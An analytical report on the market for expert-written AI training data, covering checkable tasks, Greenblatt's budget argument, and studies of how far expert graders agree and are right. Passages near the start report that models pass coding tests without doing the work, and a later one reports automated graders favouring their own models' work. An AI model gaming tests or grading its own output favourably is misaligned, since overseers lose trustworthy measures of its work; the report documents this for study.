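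Even coding is only partly checkable. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions pass the tests, but the tests don't measure which ones make better engineering trade-offs. Models also find ways to pass tests without doing the work, so a task's author has to keep revising the grader. In maths, a correct final answer can hide bad reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, covers work that used them to penalise spurious steps that would get past a check of the final answer. It also cites a training experiment in which programmed checks and rubrics worked better together than either did alone.

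A vendor could try to make professional work checkable by dividing it into small steps, but seanzcai, who advises companies on training data, thinks this often goes wrong. If a vendor divides a job into 200 artificial steps, a model's score measures how well it handles the vendor's design rather than the job. For example, a contract review might become a list of clauses to find, when the hard part is deciding which clauses the client should reject.

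### How much of the spending is checkable

Nobody publishes a breakdown of spending by type of grader, so any estimate depends on how much of the spending goes to RL environments and how much of that goes to tasks with strictly checkable answers. Both shares are uncertain. For the first, Anthropic's $1 billion would be about half of the $2 billion per company implied by the larger market estimate, but Kourabi and Patel describe Anthropic as an unusually aggressive buyer. For the second, heavy demand for coding suggests a high share, but Foody's account of Mercor's work suggests otherwise.

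| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of expert-data spending that goes to environments | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Share of environment spending that is strictly checkable | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Strictly checkable share of all spending | 12% | 30% | 56% |

These percentages are guesses, and they leave out checkable material sold without an environment, such as maths problems with saved answers. Still, strictly checkable tasks would make up most of the market only under fairly extreme assumptions. The shift to checkable tasks probably explains a large part of the growth, especially in coding, but it doesn't explain why a developer would pay a lawyer $400 an hour to write a rubric.

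Checkable tasks could be a much larger share of what models practise on than of what developers pay for, because some are very cheap to make. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated process that turned 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, into 21,336 usable tasks, using tests the original programmers had already written. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub. At $1,000 each, these would have cost almost $25 million.

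Developers have less need to hire experts where a cheap programmed check already exists, so they tend to spend on experts for work that lacks one. For example, a program can check whether a model issued a refund, but not whether it handled an angry customer well. Kourabi and Patel report that spending has also picked up in photography, music and design, where hardly anything can be strictly checked. Foody expects demand to grow for tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours, and for simulated colleagues that a model has to work with. People tell him that 60% or 70% of the tasks in their jobs involve someone else, and he estimates that about 1% of AI tests measure this kind of work.

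## The view that the spending reveals little

A developer can pay a lawyer $400 an hour and still spend only a small fraction of its computing budget on lawyers. On this view, expert data is a small item in a very large budget, and AI would progress almost as fast without most of it. The growth in spending would then be weak evidence of what developers value, because companies whose budgets grow this quickly buy more of everything.

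### Greenblatt's argument

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, has estimated how much AI progress depends on this spending. In the August 2026 podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, Patel told him that a huge data industry had "systematically collected and codified expert human judgment" and that this explained much of AI's recent progress. Greenblatt replied that removing the last two doublings of experts' work wouldn't make a huge difference. He later wrote that if each company spent only about $100 million a year on having experts make or label individual pieces of data, AI progress would be less than 25% slower, which means a year's progress would take less than 16 months.

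The written claim is the bolder of the two. The two estimates of what a leading developer spent in 2025 are $1 billion and $2 billion. Losing two doublings would cut a $1 billion budget by 75%, to $250 million. A limit of $100 million would cut the same budget by 90%, and a $2 billion budget by 95%.

Greenblatt gives five reasons:

1. Developers spend much less on making individual pieces of data than on researchers, and less still compared with the computing for experiments. Data spending also isn't growing very fast.
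2. Many improvements in data come from research into how to make it. His example is FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages, whose makers needed almost no understanding of individual pages.
3. AI is especially good at speeding up data production. He thinks RL environments have improved since 2024 mainly because developers know better which ones to build and use huge amounts of AI labour to build them.
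4. Most labelling takes generally decent judgment, not more expertise than the model already has.
5. Models improve even where developers buy few labels. Anthropic doesn't seem to hire many mathematicians or cybersecurity experts as labellers, he says, yet its models keep getting better in both fields.

The coding tasks that developers extract automatically from GitHub give the third reason some support, as do Gunjal and colleagues' model-written rubrics, though the best of those rubrics relied on reference answers. The fourth reason is harder to reconcile with the market. If decent judgment were enough, developers could hire cheaper graduates, but the rates they pay lawyers suggest they don't believe it is, at least in law.

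The fifth argument relies on examples from maths and cybersecurity, which are favourable because programs can check many of the answers. Greenblatt told Patel that models have also improved a great deal in fields where work is hard to check, and discussed essay writing as an example. But developers were paying writers and lawyers over the same period, so this doesn't show that models would have improved as much without them.

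### Data's share of the budget

Greenblatt guessed in the debate that developers spend 10 or 20 times as much on computing as on data, though he said he didn't know exactly. Frontier developers don't publish their spending on data, but some figures for computing are available. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports total operating expenses of $17.5 billion for that quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing that puts the cost of computing rented at short notice at $5.0 billion. That is about half the most widely quoted estimate of what all developers together spent on data in 2025.

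If Greenblatt's ratios hold for Anthropic, it spends between $2 billion and $4 billion a year on data. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending $1 billion on RL environments, which would imply a ratio of 40 to 1, but the $1 billion excludes any other expert data it buys.

These comparisons depend on the year, because Anthropic's computing bill is growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on computing for research. If Anthropic also spent $1 billion on data, then data cost almost a quarter as much as research computing. Epoch AI's estimate leaves $2.9 billion for everything except computing. If $1 billion of that went to data, staff cost at most $1.9 billion, so data cost more than half as much as the entire workforce. This would undercut Greenblatt's first reason, but the $1 billion is Hovde's rough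 average for leading labs, and Anthropic may have spent much less.

The comparison is better for OpenAI because both figures are for the same company and year. ForkLog reported that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development that year, according to leaked financial documents reported by TechSpot. Data would then be about 5% of the total, which fits Greenblatt's guess well. However, the first figure is planned spending and the second is actual spending.

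| Developer and period | Data spending | Compared with | Data as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $1 billion (reported plan) | $19.18 billion, research and development (leaked documents) | 5% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $1 billion (assumed) | $4.1 billion, research computing (estimate from press reports) | 24% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026, at a yearly rate | $1 billion (assumed) | $40 billion, all computing (Epoch AI) | 2.5% |
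| | $2 billion (assumed) | $40 billion | 5% |
| | $4 billion (assumed) | $40 billion | 10% |

Data's share of AI developers' spending is probably falling. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's computing bill is growing about threefold a year, and Anthropic's a little faster. To keep pace with those bills, a data market of $10 billion in 2025 would have to reach $30 billion to $40 billion in 2026. Mercor may be growing that fast, but the other vendors' figures give little sign that they are. This weakens the case that the industry's growth shows a special demand for expert judgment, since developers' demand for computing seems to be growing faster.

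### OpenAI's forecast of falling data costs

One forecast seems to show that OpenAI expects to need experts less. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* says the company expects the cost of acquiring training data to fall from $500 million "this year" to $200 million a year towards the end of the decade. Because the headline mentions 2026, readers could easily take the $500 million as a figure for that year.

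The figure is almost certainly for 2024. The article also mentions a $14 billion loss in 2026, $44 billion of losses from 2023 to 2028 and $200 billion of spending by the end of the decade. All three numbers appear in Weinberg's *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026* (2024), a report from The Information that Siegler discusses in *OpenAI Must Scale a Massive Money Mountain*. The report came out on 9 October 2024, before most of the growth in expert data.

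The forecast may not cover expert labour. The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show*, a summary of the same documents, interprets the decline as less reliance on external data sources, then discusses OpenAI's licensing deals with media companies without mentioning expert labour. "Acquiring" data also describes licensing a newspaper's archive more naturally than paying a lawyer to write rubrics. The forecast therefore probably concerns licensed content, but the published accounts don't confirm this.

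The later OpenAI plan that ForkLog reported suggests the opposite. It allots $8 billion to experts and environments in 2030, 40 times the $200 million in the older forecast. Either the two forecasts cover different things or OpenAI reversed its plans in about a year.

Neither is a reliable guide to 2030. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* shows that OpenAI's forecast of how much cash it would burn in 2026 rose from about $8 billion in early 2025 to $25 billion a year later.

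### The case that progress depends on bought data

Patel responded to the small share by saying that oil is only 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it. He's right that a budget share doesn't measure what would happen if the item disappeared. Whether data resembles oil depends on what developers could use in its place. Most cars can run only on fuel made from oil, but a developer that lost its physicians would still have medical textbooks, published cases and tasks written by AI.

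Greenblatt's limit also allows for some expert work. If vendors pass on two-thirds of the $100 million to experts who earn $90 an hour, the money buys about 740,000 hours a year, or 370 people working full time. Patel believes each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. If each skill took 300 experts ten hours apiece, the budget would cover about 250 skills a year, but at 500 hours apiece, or about three months of full-time work, it would cover only five. Greenblatt thinks most fields are shallow enough that a model with good general skills can pick them up quickly.

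Patel also cited a Business Insider report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize, which makes coding environments. Greenblatt replied that if spending reveals importance, then computing and staff must matter much more than data. A company's price also covers its employees and their methods, which he would count as research.

Patel also argues, in his essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast, that data must be driving progress because freely available models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He reasons that competitors can collect a leading model's answers, but not its training tricks, through its public interface. However, those answers reflect everything that went into the model, including the tricks. If copying answers works this well, followers can also get much of the benefit of expert data without hiring experts.

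In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren (2025) thinks better data accounts for a large fraction of "algorithmic progress", a term forecasters often use for any improvement that extra computing doesn't explain. The main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model with nearly the same design and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but far better results. Beren attributes the difference to larger datasets that closely match the skills developers test. Beren concedes that data costs much less than computing and that the essay's evidence is "theoretically just vibes".

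Much of the data Beren describes is synthetic (generated by models), so experts wouldn't deserve all the credit even if the essay is right. One reader agreed with the essay but replied that data progress still counts, because a company that keeps finding skills its models lack and building the data to teach them might automate most jobs within a decade or so. The person who reposted the essay for discussion later decided that the title was overstated and that computing was the main driver.

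Other readers debated a study of a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency. The study accounted for all but a factor of three of that gain without citing better data as a cause, so better data seems to have contributed little. However, the study measured how well models predict a fixed body of text. Better data probably helps more with practical tasks, and this measure could miss those improvements.

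Beren proposed a direct test: train old and new model designs on old and new data. Patel and a college student, Jerry Han, ran a small version of it, reported in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined public model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025 and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7.

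This is evidence that data matters, but it shows almost nothing about the value of hiring experts. Most of the datasets were different selections from the same scrape of the web, and Patel and Han note that they didn't study data made by human experts. Their largest training runs also took only about 1/30,000 as much computing as GPT-3 did in 2020, and they suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models. Greenblatt would count that filtering as research, so the result fits his second reason at least as well as it fits Patel's view.

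Greenblatt suggested testing the disputed point by comparing two post-training processes. One would use today's methods, internet data and very few experts, and the other would use 2024's methods and a great many experts. He expects the first to do quite well, but he said the test would be awkward to run because the result could depend on which model each process started from.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) takes a position between the two. It suggests that if AI surpassed the experts and could no longer learn from them, each step of progress might take 50% longer. Greenblatt's upper limit, a third longer, is not far from this but concerns a different situation. But Forethought thinks that what models learn in RL environments still transfers only modestly to other work. If so, Greenblatt's fifth reason is weak, and doing without lawyers would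 hurt a model's legal work more than its progress in maths suggests.

### Budget share and influence

Even if Greenblatt is right, paying experts could be an excellent investment. Suppose Anthropic spends $2 billion a year on data, and losing nearly all of that data would slow its progress by 20%. A year's progress would then take 15 months. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so falling three months behind its rivals could easily cost it more than $2 billion.

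His estimate also concerns how fast models improve, not what they learn to do. Suppose the physician had mistyped the −6 in her warfarin rubric as +6. Her fee and the computing bill would be the same, but training would reward telling the patient to stop her medicine. The model might still improve just as quickly at everything else. A developer could therefore cut its spending on experts by 90% with little change in its overall rate of progress, and still end up with a model that gives noticeably different medical or legal advice.

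But because the share is small, it is more informative to see whether a developer pays for checks on its experts' work. Hiring second experts to do the checking might add 20% to a data budget of $2 billion, or $400 million, which is 1% of Anthropic's yearly spending on computing. A developer that skipped such checks might lack time or qualified people, but the cost would hardly explain the decision.

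## How far experts agree, are right, and can judge models as good as they are

A second expert's check is worth paying for only if experts can tell good answers from bad ones. Researchers can measure experts' agreement on almost any task, but their accuracy only where somebody knows the answer. Both may change as models improve, because a physician who easily corrected a chatbot in 2023 may find much less to correct in a model from 2026.

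### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two people reach the same verdict. Suppose two physicians, A and B, read the same 100 model answers and mark whether each meets a criterion from a rubric.

| | B: met | B: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: met** | 66 | 11 | 77 |
| **A: not met** | 11 | 12 | 23 |
| **Total** | 77 | 23 | 100 |

They agree on 66 + 12 = 78 answers, but two physicians who both mark generously will often agree by luck. If each had handed out 77 marks of "met" at random, both would have said "met" on 0.77 × 0.77, or 59.3%, of the answers and "not met" on 0.23 × 0.23, or 5.3%. Chance alone would therefore produce 64.6% agreement.

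Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the largest value it could take:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Here Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Physicians A and B get (0.78 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or 0.38, which is just below moderate agreement (0.41 to 0.60 by a common rule of thumb). If each had marked only half the answers as met and they had still agreed on 78, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.56.

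The correction matters most for rare, serious errors. Suppose A and B each flag two of the 100 answers as dangerous but never flag the same one. They agree on 96 answers, so a vendor could truthfully advertise 96% agreement. But kappa is slightly below zero, because the physicians agree no more often than two people who each flagged two answers at random would.

### Agreement on open-ended work

The invented table resembles the results from OpenAI's HealthBench, for which physicians marked whether model answers met particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these marks from 186 physicians. Nearly every case had marks from two physicians, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of the marks were "met", most of the agreement would be expected by chance, and kappa is roughly 0.36.

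HealthBench's physicians judged one criterion at a time, while the graders for OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared whole pieces of professional work. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own jobs in 44 occupations. For 220 of these tasks, other members of the same occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

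The graders agreed 70.8% of the time, on a measure that gives partial credit. Each verdict is scored 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is better and 0.5 for a tie. Opposite verdicts count as no agreement, and a win paired with a tie counts as half. Patwardhan and colleagues didn't report kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, because they considered it a poor fit for ordered scores, although versions of it for ordered scores exist. Graders who guessed, but favoured the human as often as the real graders did, would agree at least 50% of the time, so the chance-corrected figure is at most about 0.42.

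Agreement was much lower when researchers judged plans for work nobody had done yet. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to rate 135 research proposals, all written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The study measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, so that partners could not raise the result by persuading each other.

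Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, they agreed 49% of the time. Discussion seems to have helped only when a researcher reported strong confidence, where agreement rose from 59% to 68%. When a researcher reported medium confidence, agreement fell from 49% to 42%. The confidence labels may therefore be more useful than the discussions, although the samples were small.

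Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from the clearest cases, 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference 77% of the time.

| Study | What experts judged | Raw agreement | Kappa, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Whether an answer met one criterion | 77.5% | 0.36 |
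| GDPval | A model's work against a professional's | 70.8% | At most 0.42 |
| TASTE, before discussion | Two research proposals | 53% | 0.06 |
| TASTE, final benchmark | Two proposals, clear cases only | 77% | 0.54 |

Raw agreement is almost the same on HealthBench and the final TASTE benchmark, but chance accounts for much more of it on HealthBench. A buyer who compared vendors on raw agreement would mostly be measuring how often each vendor's experts say yes.

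The 77% estimates how often one researcher's scores match another's strongest opinions. Baig and colleagues call it an estimate of researchers' accuracy, but nobody carried out the proposed research to see which ideas worked. With so few pairs, the figure could easily be off by nine points in either direction.

Most of these numbers aren't low by the standards of medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time, and trials of psychiatric diagnosis in which kappa for major depression was 0.28. Experts who grade AI's answers and finished work seem to disagree about as much as experts do in their ordinary jobs. The exception is the unfiltered judgments of research proposals, whose kappa of 0.06 is far below the figure for depression.

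### Why experts disagree

A developer could do little to reduce disagreement in HealthBench's marks by dropping unusually strict or careless physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in the marks and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The other 81.8% came from the particular combination of physician, criterion and answer, or from chance. When they removed the votes of the seven most extreme physicians, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

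They also found no sign that giving physicians cases in their own specialties would help. But they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had marked, and they admit this crude method could have missed a real benefit.

Missing information made more difference. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of HealthBench's questions as lacking context or using ambiguous wording, and others as uncertain because medicine has no clear answer. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of the cases with missing or ambiguous information, but on 13.4% of those where the uncertainty was purely medical, almost the same as the 13.2% for questions with no uncertainty. Perhaps physicians easily agree that an answer should admit what medicine doesn't know, but fill in missing facts differently.

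The warfarin question has this weakness. It doesn't mention whether the patient has allergies or how well her kidneys work, so two physicians could reasonably disagree about whether to switch her antibiotic. A more careful task writer would remove that source of disagreement by adding a sentence. Still, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians agreed, so most of the disagreement would remain.

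Baig and colleagues recorded their researchers' discussions and used a language model to sort the causes:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about what an experiment would find or how future AI will behave | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
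| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question that prompted it | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About 37% of these disagreements came from misreading, confusing text, unclear instructions or gaps in knowledge, which more time and better materials could reduce. The researchers had an hour and a half for 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. Another 44% came from different forecasts or priorities. Experiments might eventually settle the forecasts, but the developer has to choose the priorities, because expertise can't establish, for example, whether novelty deserves twice the weight of tractability.

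GDPval suggests that giving graders more time improves agreement only up to a point. Its graders spent over an hour on each comparison and still disagreed often. At $90 an hour, each comparison would cost more than $90, compared with $9 for a six-minute judgment.

A physician might also disagree with herself. Nobody asked HealthBench's physicians to mark the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't separate stable differences of opinion from momentary ones. They point to research on breast biopsies in which pathologists who saw the same borderline slide again repeated their original diagnosis only 53% of the time. If HealthBench's physicians are similarly inconsistent, a developer could reduce much of the disagreement by averaging more marks, as with any random error. To resolve stable differences of opinion, the developer would have to decide whose opinion should count.

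### Clear calls and close calls

Experts agree less often when two answers are close in quality. Among TASTE researchers with strong confidence, agreement on proposals written for the same question rose from 68% to 83% when the study counted only pairs scored at least two points apart. For proposals written for different questions, it rose from 64% to 79%. The second result is based on far more pairs.

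Filtering this way is expensive. The post-discussion results for proposals on the same question drew on 353 comparisons. Requiring strong confidence left 65, and requiring a two-point gap left fewer than 20. A developer that applied the same standard to its own data would discard about 95% of what it had paid for, including nearly all the fine distinctions.

On GDPval, agreement was highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that graders could more easily tell these models' work from a professional's. That is probably true, but chance agreement, which kappa corrects for, may be another reason. GPT-4o, the oldest model tested, beat the human only 12.5% of the time. Two graders who ignored the files and independently picked the human 87.5% of the time would agree on about 78% of comparisons, leaving ties aside. GPT-5 won 39.0% of the time, and graders guessing at that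 rate would agree on only 52%. Raw agreement would therefore fall as models improved, even if graders remained just as perceptive.

HealthBench's results have a similar complication. Physicians split on 38.5% of cases among the answers with the lowest pass rates and on 1.9% among those that almost everyone passed. Part of this difference is true by definition, because a pass rate near 50% means physicians split. Borgohain and Mariathas removed most of this overlap between pass rate and disagreement by judging each answer's quality from other marks, and a real but much smaller effect remained.

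Pathology shows the same pattern. Pathologists matched the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time overall, but 48% of the time for atypia, a borderline category between harmless and cancerous tissue.

Agreement clearly falls on close calls, although GDPval and HealthBench both make the fall look steeper than it is. Developers will face more close calls as models improve.

Expert judgments can be useful even when agreement is low. If every comparison had a right answer and experts made independent errors, 53% agreement would mean each expert was right about 62% of the time, and 71% agreement would mean about 82%. A developer could learn from either, but would need many more judgments at 62%. However, it is doubtful that every comparison between research proposals has a right answer, and the true figure behind the 53% could be anywhere from 50% to about 70%.

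### Accuracy where somebody knows the answer

Exam questions allow a more direct test, because each comes with an answer that its author believes is correct. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from 2023, was for years the standard example. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with PhDs scored only 65% on questions in their own fields, though skilled people from outside those fields scored 34% even with access to the web.

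OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 96.3% on GPQA's 198 hardest questions. It matched the answer key on about 191 of them, so the key is probably wrong on seven at most, unless the model learned some wrong answers from copies of the test in its training data. An expert who spends hours writing a question about a familiar topic therefore seems to be much more accurate than one who has to answer someone else's question. Writing questions is closer to producing the tasks and reference answers that vendors sell, while answering them is closer to grading.

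Experts wrote the hard questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but nobody checked them thoroughly. The Center for AI Safety and the data vendor Scale AI gathered the 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors and offered $500,000 in prizes. Reviewers with graduate degrees read each question but didn't have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*).

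FutureHouse, a research organisation that applies AI to science, then used human reviewers and AI to check the biology and chemistry questions. It concluded that published literature showed about 29% of the answers to be wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

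Phan and colleagues had already audited two samples of 300 questions before releasing the exam. Outside experts challenged answers, the question writers could defend them, and the estimated disagreement rate across the public questions was 15.4%. In reply to FutureHouse, the team reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and found a rate of about 18%. If they had counted a question as faulty whenever a single expert objected, the rate would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's result. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must object before a question counts as faulty.

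Phan and colleagues have a good argument for requiring more than one reviewer to object. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed, and it confirmed the original answer. A lone objector might have missed something similar. The same examples also count against majority votes, because the one informed reviewer was right and the rest were wrong. Some of the team worked at Scale AI, and they had an interest in defending the exam, but they also promised a regularly corrected version.

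A more thorough revision came from Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, sorted all 2,500 questions:

| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct as published | 668 | 27% |
| Revised and then approved | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

Many revisions changed only the wording of a question or the explanation of its answer, and the uncertain group includes questions that the reviewers lacked the expertise to settle, so the review does not prove that three-quarters of the answers were wrong. The change in models' scores is a better guide to how much of the exam was faulty. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been faulty. If the whole improvement came from those questions, they made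 up between about a sixth and a third of the exam.

Even so, a fifth or a quarter is probably too high an estimate of how often experts write wrong answers, because contributors to the exam could submit a question only if leading models failed it. A wrong answer key makes models likely to fail, since even a correct answer is marked wrong. Phan and colleagues logged about 70,000 attempts, and roughly 13,000 questions got through. Suppose each attempt was a different question, 5% had wrong keys, and no model happened to give the wrong answer that the key required. All 3,500 faulty questions would then get through and make up 27% of the 13,000.

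Developers who buy expert data may have the same problem. They want tasks that their current model fails, and tend to discard those it usually passes. If a task's reference answer is wrong, the model's correct answers are marked as failures, so developers tend to keep the task even after the model can solve it. As the model improves, experts' mistakes account for a larger share of its remaining failures.

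### Judging models as good as the expert

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that the traditional way of testing models no longer works. It relied on text-only questions that were easy to grade and that human experts could answer within hours. The newsletter recommends dropping at least one of the old requirements, which include experts doing better than the model. If experts no longer have to do better, someone else has to determine whether the model is right.

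A simple calculation shows why this is hard. Suppose a physician can tell whether a model's answer is correct 80% of the time, whether it's right or wrong. Her skill stays the same as the models get better, but her objections become less trustworthy:

| Answers the model gets right | Answers she objects to | Objections that are justified |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 70% | 38% | 63% |
| 90% | 26% | 31% |
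| 96% | 22% | 14% |

Six out of seven of her objections to the best model's answers are mistaken. A developer that trained the model on them uncorrected would often teach it to give up correct answers.

She can still be useful if the developer rechecks the answers she objects to. With a model that is right 90% of the time, she objects to 26% of its answers, and those include 80% of its errors. If a second physician of equal skill independently objects to the same answer, the chance that it's wrong rises from 31% to 64%, and a third objection raises it to 88%. So paying several experts per answer becomes more worthwhile as models improve, even though each expert finds fewer errors.

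For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues took cases where a grader had preferred the human's work to GPT-5's and asked other experts how bad the model's version was. In 23% of these ratings, the new expert thought the model's work was better. In about 29%, the expert considered it unfit for use, including roughly 3% where they thought it would be catastrophic in practice. In most of the rest, the expert found it acceptable but weaker than the human's. The 29% suggests that experts could still find serious faults in a leading model's work in 2025. The strongest model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons, so graders were already judging work roughly as good as their own.

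The experts may sometimes have recognised which model produced the work, and favoured it or marked it down for that reason. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

If models can grade as well as experts, developers have less reason to pay for expert grading. How closely models match experts varies by task. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, the language model GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians on HealthBench about as well as physicians agreed with each other. On GDPval, an automated grader built on GPT-5 agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points below the experts' agreement with each other. The grader did worse on work from strong OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models favour their own output.

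On TASTE, the gap was much wider. In August 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and chance could explain the other leading models' results. Some models changed their estimates by as much as 25 percentage points when the two proposals switched places. Models also gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, the models' agreement with researchers rose by 17 points. Some of the gap may therefore be easy to close, but this test covered only 18 pairs.

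All three comparisons use experts' opinions as the standard, so it is hard to show that a model grades better than the experts do. If experts are right 82% of the time, two of them will agree about 71% of the time, and a flawless grader will agree with each of them 82% of the time, only 11 points more often. Under the same assumptions, GDPval's automated grader would be right about 74% of the time, so experts would still have been worth hiring for that work in 2025.

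### Experts with help from AI

Developers can also give experts models to work with. In HLE-Verified, outside specialists assessed each question and answer, while several strong models attempted the question eight times. When the models' answers consistently differed from the answer key, Alibaba's own experts could examine the question more closely before deciding. For questions that needed repair, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, models suggested others, and an expert chose the final version.

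The result suggests that models are good at finding experts' mistakes. Models' confidence in their answers was strongly associated with errors in the published question or key, and their scores rose sharply once the experts had made corrections. However, the models had helped with those corrections. If the experts deferred to them too readily, the revised answers would match the models' answers even where these were wrong, and scores would still rise. Zhai and colleagues kept the final decision with people, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

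The medical calculations that Ye and colleagues corrected are better evidence, because physicians worked out the disputed answers themselves, and their results matched the newer model's far more often than the original key's. But those tasks were arithmetic from patient notes. A model that helps someone grade a legal memo or research plan could be persuasive but wrong, especially if it has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the work.

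GDPval was more cautious. OpenAI's models screened each task for errors and omissions before experts reviewed it, and the experts were told to treat the models' comments as suggestions. The screening probably saved time, but because every task went through it, the study can't show how much better or worse the experts would have done without it.

### A study that would settle the question

A convincing study would ask professionals to judge work from current frontier models in cases where the organisers know the truth and the graders can't look it up. In law, the organisers could take two sound drafts of a contract and add to one of them a clause that cancels the limit on liability. In mathematics, they could use written proofs that a computer has verified or rejected. Planted flaws may be easier to spot than the ones models produce, so some cases should use real model errors that surfaced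 only later, such as a calculation that failed an audit.

The flaws would need to range from fatal to trivial, to show how quickly accuracy falls as two answers get closer in quality. The organisers would randomly assign each professional to work alone or with a model's help, and have the model judge the same cases alone. At least five people would judge each case, and some would judge it again a month later without warning. Borgohain and Mariathas most want this repeat test for physicians, because it would separate real differences of opinion from inconsistency.

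Research proposals would be much harder to include. The human-written proposals behind TASTE allowed for four months of work and up to $15,000 a month in computing. Carrying out 50 proposals of that size would cost up to $3 million in computing alone, and a good idea can still fail through bad luck.

In the other fields, any frontier developer could afford to run such a study privately. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75% takes about 1,250 independent judgments from experts with help and another 1,250 from experts without it. If each judgment takes an hour and experts are paid $90 an hour, that comes to $225,000. Repeat judgments and several graders per case might triple it to $675,000, about 0.03% of a $2 billion data budget.

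## Whether buyers check expert data and reject bad work

Paying for checks would suggest that developers care about reliability, but they don't publish how much expert data they reject. The evidence comes from vendors' procedures, a few public datasets, leaked documents and the workers themselves.

### Screening and hidden questions

Many vendors screen applicants with an AI interviewer. The Verge and New York Magazine spoke to more than 30 data workers for *You Could Be Next*, a March 2026 feature reposted as *你可能會是下個目標*. One, a former journalist they call Katya, had a video interview with Mercor's AI, which asked specific questions about her résumé. A few weeks later, Mercor offered her a job if she signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software.

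Automated interviews cost so little that a vendor can hold thousands, and they should screen out people who can't discuss the field they claim to know. They are much less useful for predicting how carefully someone will work after dozens of tasks.

Hidden test questions can catch carelessness later on. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study in which people labelled posts about well-being, mixed three test items into every 30 posts, each with an instruction to choose a particular label. The researchers discarded the work of anyone who failed two of the three. If there were four labels, a person clicking at random would fail the test 84% of the time, but one who read half the posts and guessed at the rest would fail only 32% of the time. A chatbot would nearly always pass by following the instructions.

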